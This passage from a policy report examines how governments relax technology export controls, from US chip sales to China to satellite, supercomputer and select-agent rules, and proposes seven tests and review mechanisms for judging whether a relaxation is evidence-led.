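The restored ban would protect less than an unbroken one, because chips already delivered would stay in China. If Nvidia sold China 200,000 B300 chips in 2028, those chips would have the raw processing power of about 680,000 H200s.

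Lifting the ban in 2029 might also achieve less than exporters hope. An opinion article in The Business Times calls Huawei's protected home market the strongest remaining argument against the controls. If Huawei has caught up by 2029, Chinese companies may not want many American chips. A forecast of whether the ban will survive therefore needs a separate estimate of what chips China can make.

Some effects of the other bills could outlast their repeal. If the MATCH Act persuades the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own limits on equipment, a later US president could not remove those limits alone. Nvidia has also begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, and could keep doing so even if the Chip Security Act were repealed.

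### Would the method have worked before?

We can start from a 10% risk in a new president's first year and apply the same kind of adjustment to earlier controls. These are rough reconstructions, and we already know the outcomes, so a match supports the method only weakly, while a miss is more informative.

| Control | Estimated risk of relaxation in the first year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite law, 2001 and 2009 | 5%, because only Congress could undo it | Survived both years |
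| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | About 50%, after increases of half for party disagreement, industry opposition, newness and allied objections | BIS abandoned enforcement within four months |
| Biden's AI order, 2025 | About 34%, after the first three of those increases | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| Supercomputer threshold, 2001 | About 15%, after an increase for industry pressure | Bush more than doubled it within a year |
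| Ban on selling H200s to China, 2025 | About 10%, with party agreement and industry pressure cancelling out | BIS ended it five days before the first anniversary |

The estimate for Biden's order was too low because it left out the Republican platform's pledge to repeal the order. A pledge that specific should replace the base rate rather than adjust it. The supercomputer threshold's own history was a better guide to its future than the record of executive orders. Clinton had raised the threshold four times in the 18 months before Bush took office, so another increase was likely whoever won.

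The H200 is the most serious failure. The 2024 election result gave forecasters little warning of the relaxation, although it came within a year of the inauguration and another president might have refused the sales. Trump's administration had even tightened the China controls in April 2025, so the largest relaxation of the chip limits came from a government already in office, with no election between its tightening and its loosening. Clinton's increases in the supercomputer limits and his 1996 transfer of satellite controls to the Commerce Department also came between elections or after he had won a second term, without any change of party. A forecast that starts at the next inauguration would leave out the period in which such decisions are most likely.

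## Tests for telling evidence-led relaxation from dilution

Whether or not an election comes first, anyone who wants to know if a relaxation is justified has to examine the proposal itself. These seven questions can help:

1. Harm: does the evidence concern the harm, or only the cost of the control?
2. Timing: did the government publish it before deciding?
3. Source: does it come from someone who does not gain from the relaxation?
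4. Symmetry: would the government have asked for the same standard of proof before tightening?
5. Replacement: does another safeguard do the work of the old one?
6. Monitoring: will somebody track the effects, with a stated trigger for restoring the control?
7. Undoing: could a later government reverse the effects if the judgement proves wrong?

The choice of questions and the scores given below are this report's own judgements.

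### What each test catches, and how to game it

A control can be expensive and still necessary, so evidence of its cost does not show that the risk has fallen. The usual way around the harm test is to present a cost as a security problem. Clinton's 1999 report on computer exports did this by stressing the military's need for a strong computer industry. A similar argument about AI is that safeguards slow down a country that must stay ahead of its rivals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies and rejects three assumptions behind this argument: that a lead gained by dropping safeguards will last, that safeguards slow innovation badly, and that the country ends up safer overall. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That narrowing also weakens the case for some safeguards, because a rule that binds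 only American developers cannot keep others from gaining a capability for long if they catch up this quickly. A government that relies on the competition argument could still publish evidence for each assumption.

Publishing the evidence before the decision lets outsiders find mistakes while they can still affect the result. Officials can get around this by publishing a summary that overstates its sources. GAO found that Clinton's 1999 report implied a larger foreign supply of powerful computers than was supported by a study his Defense and Commerce departments had sponsored. GAO could catch this because it had the study, so the test should require officials to publish the underlying work as well as the summary.

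People who profit from a relaxation have a reason to select evidence that favors it. They may also know the market best, so it makes more sense to have someone else check their claims than to ignore them. Checking can take little work. GAO disproved the 2002 forecast about Itanium servers largely by contacting the ten companies named in it.

Money can also compromise the people who do the checking. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a prominent article on the subject did not list the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. It also cites research in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Readers need to know about these ties, even though they don't make the academics wrong.

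Officials fail the symmetry test if they hold evidence they dislike to a stricter standard. In 2001 the US government did not tighten its computer limit when its own nuclear security agency warned about China's weapons designers, but months later it raised the limit based on a sales forecast. A government can pass the test by requiring very little evidence in either direction, so passing means little on its own.

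We can check a replacement safeguard by tracing one way the harm might happen through the old rules and the new ones. Governments sometimes count existing safeguards as replacements, or safeguards against a different harm, such as the EU's new bans on abusive AI-generated images.

A trigger states in advance which finding will restore the control. For example, a licence requirement might return automatically if inspectors cannot locate more than 2% of the exported machines. Officials can weaken a trigger by making it vague or by not doing the monitoring. The defence act for fiscal 2000 required a yearly assessment of what exports of sensitive technology had done for countries of concern, and a separate review of computer exports to China. According to GAO, the Defense Department had not completed these studies by August 2002.

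The last test follows from the fact that releasing a technology is harder to undo than restricting it. Ministers can get around the test by promising to reimpose the control if necessary, but reimposing it would not undo the effects of the release.

### How the cases score

In biology, for comparison, the United States keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could do severe damage if released deliberately. Laboratories must register to hold them. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), a rule from the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, removed five agents from the list, including African horse sickness virus and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people.

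APHIS first asked for comments on removing seven agents and later proposed removing five. It received 69 comments on the proposal and answered the objections in the final rule. One opponent warned that insects able to carry African horse sickness live in the United States, where no vaccine is available. The agency replied that an attacker would need the virus and the insects in the same place, and that vaccines exist abroad. In the same review, the health and agriculture departments tightened controls on Nipah virus, which kills many of the people it infects, by moving it into the strictest tier. After receiving comments, the health department dropped a plan to take botulism-causing bacteria out of that tier, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

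| Relaxation | Harm | Timing | Source | Symmetry | Replacement | Monitoring | Undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, 1996 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Satellites, 1996 | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Partly | No | No |
| Supercomputers, 2002 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Satellites, 2012–14 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
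| Select agents, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No | No | No | Unclear | No | No | Partly |
| H200 sales, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| South Korea's fines, 2026 | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic order, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| EU high-risk delay, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

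Britain and Canada are missing because neither loosened an AI control that was in force. Reasonable people could dispute several of the scores:

- Supercomputers 1996, source: the Stanford team had no computers to sell, so this is a yes, even though GAO found no data behind its main conclusion.
- Supercomputers 2002, timing: Congress received the sales forecast before the change, but the better argument, about clusters, came six months after it.
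- Satellites 2012–14, source: the administration wanted the reform, but the assessment came from the two departments whose officials had opposed the 1996 transfer.
- Satellites 2012–14, symmetry: Congress had tightened the control in 1998 on less evidence than the departments gave for relaxing it.
- Select agents, replacement: the remaining laboratory guidance and disease reporting protect against accidents and outbreaks more than against theft.
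- Diffusion Rule, replacement: BIS issued guidance on diversion the same day, but it did not cap how many chips a country could buy.
- H200, symmetry: this is a yes only because the standard was low both ways, as the bargaining over the H20 showed.
- Anthropic order, symmetry: Commerce published no findings when it imposed the order and none when it lifted it.
- Anthropic order, source: a verdict on the safeguards published by the government's own testing centre, and not only reported by Anthropic, would have changed the score.
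- EU delay, symmetry: the Commission normally compares options before it proposes new duties, but did not do so before postponing these.
- EU delay, monitoring: the duties return on fixed dates, which is firmer than most triggers, but no finding of harm would bring them back sooner.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because weak evidence matters more when a decision is hard to reverse. South Korea's ministry offered little evidence for suspending fines, but it can start imposing them again at any time, so a wrong decision would do limited damage. The H200 decision had equally little evidence behind it, and nobody can recall the chips once they are in Chinese data centres.

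None of the ten relaxations fully met the monitoring test. The two best-justified ones, the satellite reform and the select-agent rule, both followed a review that Congress had ordered. But a required report was not enough by itself, because the supercomputer increases came with one too. The difference may be that a weak report could have stopped the satellite reform, which needed a vote in Congress, or the select-agent rule, which had to go through public comment. A president could raise the computer threshold whatever his report contained.

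### Who should have to prove what

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as when tobacco and fossil fuel companies kept asking for more research to put off rules that would hurt them. They also think the available evidence on AI is skewed, because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens.

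Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, meaning one that limits what developers may do with their systems. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers go about their work, because rules such as requiring them to register a model or report incidents would supply the missing information. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

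One group they criticize is Bommasani and colleagues, who want risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit to far-reaching policies. But Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to produce evidence. In later work they recommend testing models before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, tracking harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, and differ more on how far to trust people who ask for proof.

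The comparison with tobacco has limits. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking kills, and the companies denied it. The evidence for some AI dangers is still thin, so a request for more evidence may be sincere. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but a small company might disagree if it is unsure whether a rule applies to it.

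Both groups mainly discuss new rules, but the distinction between substantive and process rules is also useful when a government removes a rule. Findings can show that a limit no longer works. But dropping a reporting duty because there is little evidence of harm is self-defeating, since the reports were a source of that evidence. Clinton's increase in the notification threshold for computer exports and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order both cut off information in this way.

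People who oppose a control can reply that many controls also began without good evidence. If imposing a restriction needs no proof but removing it does, the restriction stays by default. In 1998 Congress put even ordinary television satellites for allied buyers back on the Munitions List, and undoing that took about fifteen years. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, would reserve controls on AI computing power for harms too large to compensate afterwards, such as catastrophes or threats to national security. A government that has never shown that such a harm is plausible should not be able to keep a control indefinitely by demanding proof of safety from its critics.

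A fair rule would let officials impose a control in an emergency but give them a fixed period, perhaps six months, to publish their case for it. If they cannot justify the control, they should lift it and publish what they looked for and failed to find. That relaxation would be evidence-led, because an unsuccessful search for a risk is evidence about the risk. But officials must actually have searched, or each new government could declare its predecessor's controls unsupported and drop them on the first day.

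### Three objections to the tests

Security evidence is often secret, and publishing it might expose an informant or teach an attacker. But a government can usually publish the question it studied, its method and its conclusion, and show the rest to auditors or legislators with clearance. The 2012 satellite report drew on intelligence agencies and still gave its reasons item by item. The drawback is that the public has to take the auditor's word for the secret part. Secrecy also doesn't excuse a government that hasn't done the analysis. GAO reported in September 1998 that the Defense Department still hadn't finished a study of how other countries might use powerful computers for non-nuclear defence, more than two and a half years after the first big relaxation.

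A second problem is that some evidence, such as how a customer uses a machine, appears only after a relaxation. That is a good reason to start small and measure the result. Commerce could have let a few Chinese companies buy H200s and checked a year later whether they had ordered fewer Huawei chips, which would have tested the main argument for the sales. Instead it approved large-scale sales from the start. However, a trial is a poor idea if even a small release could cause a catastrophe, and it cannot reveal effects that take a decade to appear.

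Other disputes are about values. Two people may accept the same estimate of risk and disagree about whether more exports are worth it. No test can settle that, but the tests can show which parts of a decision rest on evidence and which on values. The select-agent law makes the value judgment explicit. Since 2018 it has required the agriculture secretary to consider whether listing a germ would hold back research on the disease, and whether that damage would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the germ off the list. Congress decided that research counts, and officials have to explain how they weigh it. This openness lets voters see what the government chose, though it does not turn dilution into evidence-led relaxation.

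### When a badly justified relaxation turns out well

The tests measure how well a government justified its decision, not whether the decision turned out to be right. The 2002 increase in the supercomputer limit and the H200 approvals both score badly, yet progress in ordinary computers soon weakened the case for the old limit, and Beijing kept most of the H200s out. A careful government can also publish good evidence, relax a control and still get a bad result through bad luck.

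A clean record after controls are relaxed can reflect good luck rather than good judgement. Suppose three unjustified relaxations each have an independent 10% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that all three turn out harmless is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so an observer would probably see no harm and conclude that the checks were unnecessary. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, which killed the crew.

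If auditors measure what happened after a relaxation and find no harm, that is evidence for the next decision. A lack of known harm is much weaker evidence if nobody checked, as with most of the computers sold to China in the 1990s.

### Scheduled reviews

A government can write some of the tests into the control, most simply by scheduling reviews, so that they do not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office. Sastry and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold can become too loose when an old technology proves newly dangerous, or too strict when anyone can buy the controlled item. They want regulators to review AI computing thresholds at least once a year, and suggest the select-agent programme as a possible model.

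That programme shows that a review can tighten and loosen controls at the same time, but also that reviews can be slow. The law requires a review every two years, yet the one that removed the five agents began public consultation in March 2020 and didn't produce a final rule until December 2024. A review of AI chips that took that long would be out of date by the time it was published. Missing the deadline needs to have a consequence, such as a freeze on any relaxation until officials have published the review.

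The wording of a review clause also matters. The European Court of Auditors found that EU laws often contain clauses requiring a later review, but many are unclear because the institutions share no guidelines for drafting them. According to LUMSA's *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*, which includes the audit's summary, the auditors thought the Commission managed its formal evaluations well but found weaknesses in its other reviews. A useful clause would state the question, the data to collect and the person who has to answer it.

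### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In theory, supporters of a control must then prove it is still needed. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung surveyed international experience with these clauses and found only limited effects on regulatory burdens so far. It notes that a rule usually became law because influential people supported it, and those people may still be there when it comes up for renewal.

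The expiry dates in the main US export control statute neither ended the controls nor forced anyone to justify them. The Export Administration Act of 1979 was originally due to expire in 1989, and Congress then renewed it for short periods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. The official note *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2001) records that it lapsed from August 1994 to November 2000 and again from August 2001. Each time, the president declared an emergency and kept the regulations in force, so exporters still needed licences. The U.S. Code (2020) shows that Congress repealed the act in August 2018. By then, it had been in force for only about nine months of the previous 24 years.

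A temporary law can expire on schedule without anyone finding out whether it was useful. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired. Temporary laws grew from 3.49% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth, but his findings challenge the idea that legislators use them as experiments to learn what works.

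American states provide more evidence, most of it about cost. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study that compared three types of state sunset law from 1963 to 2022. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that the most consistent gains came from laws that put whole agencies up for renewal, though their size varied between states. He concludes that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Quandt works for the institute, so his findings would benefit from an outside check. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits reviews in Texas with saving about $1.1 billion since 1985, but that figure does not show whether the public was any less safe.

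Legislators can also use reviews to control agencies and steer them away from the governor's agenda, according to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government*. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, which deals with emergency laws, argues that a sunset clause is an effective safeguard only if legislators draft it well and combine it with a substantive review.

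A technology control with an expiry date lapses if the legislature is too distracted or deadlocked to renew it. Putting the expiry date on the relaxation instead means that the protection returns if the legislature does nothing. This is safer where the effects of a relaxation are hard to undo, while an expiry date on the control suits one that officials imposed in a hurry without publishing evidence. The EU's postponement works like a relaxation with an expiry date, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027 unless lawmakers act again.

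### Independent audits and staged relaxation

GAO's repeated audits of the supercomputer thresholds did not stop presidents from raising them, partly because of the audits' timing. Under the 1998 defence act (text on govinfo), a new threshold could not take effect until 60 days after the president reported to Congress. GAO published its audit of the January 2002 increase that August, about five months after the waiting period had ended. An audit would have more influence if the relaxation could not start until the auditor had reported, with a deadline so that a slow audit could not block it indefinitely.

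A government can also relax a control in stages and learn from each one. The select-agent review did this on a small scale when it let laboratories hold up to 200 milligrams of certain conotoxins, poisons found in sea snails, without registering. The previous limit was 100 milligrams.

Relaxing controls in stages helps only if someone studies the first stage before the second begins. Satellites were transferred to Commerce's control in two groups, in 1992 and 1996, and between those transfers Commerce cleared Hughes's rocket analysis for China. If the second transfer had depended on an audit of how Commerce had handled the first group, officials might have found the problem before they moved the more sensitive satellites.
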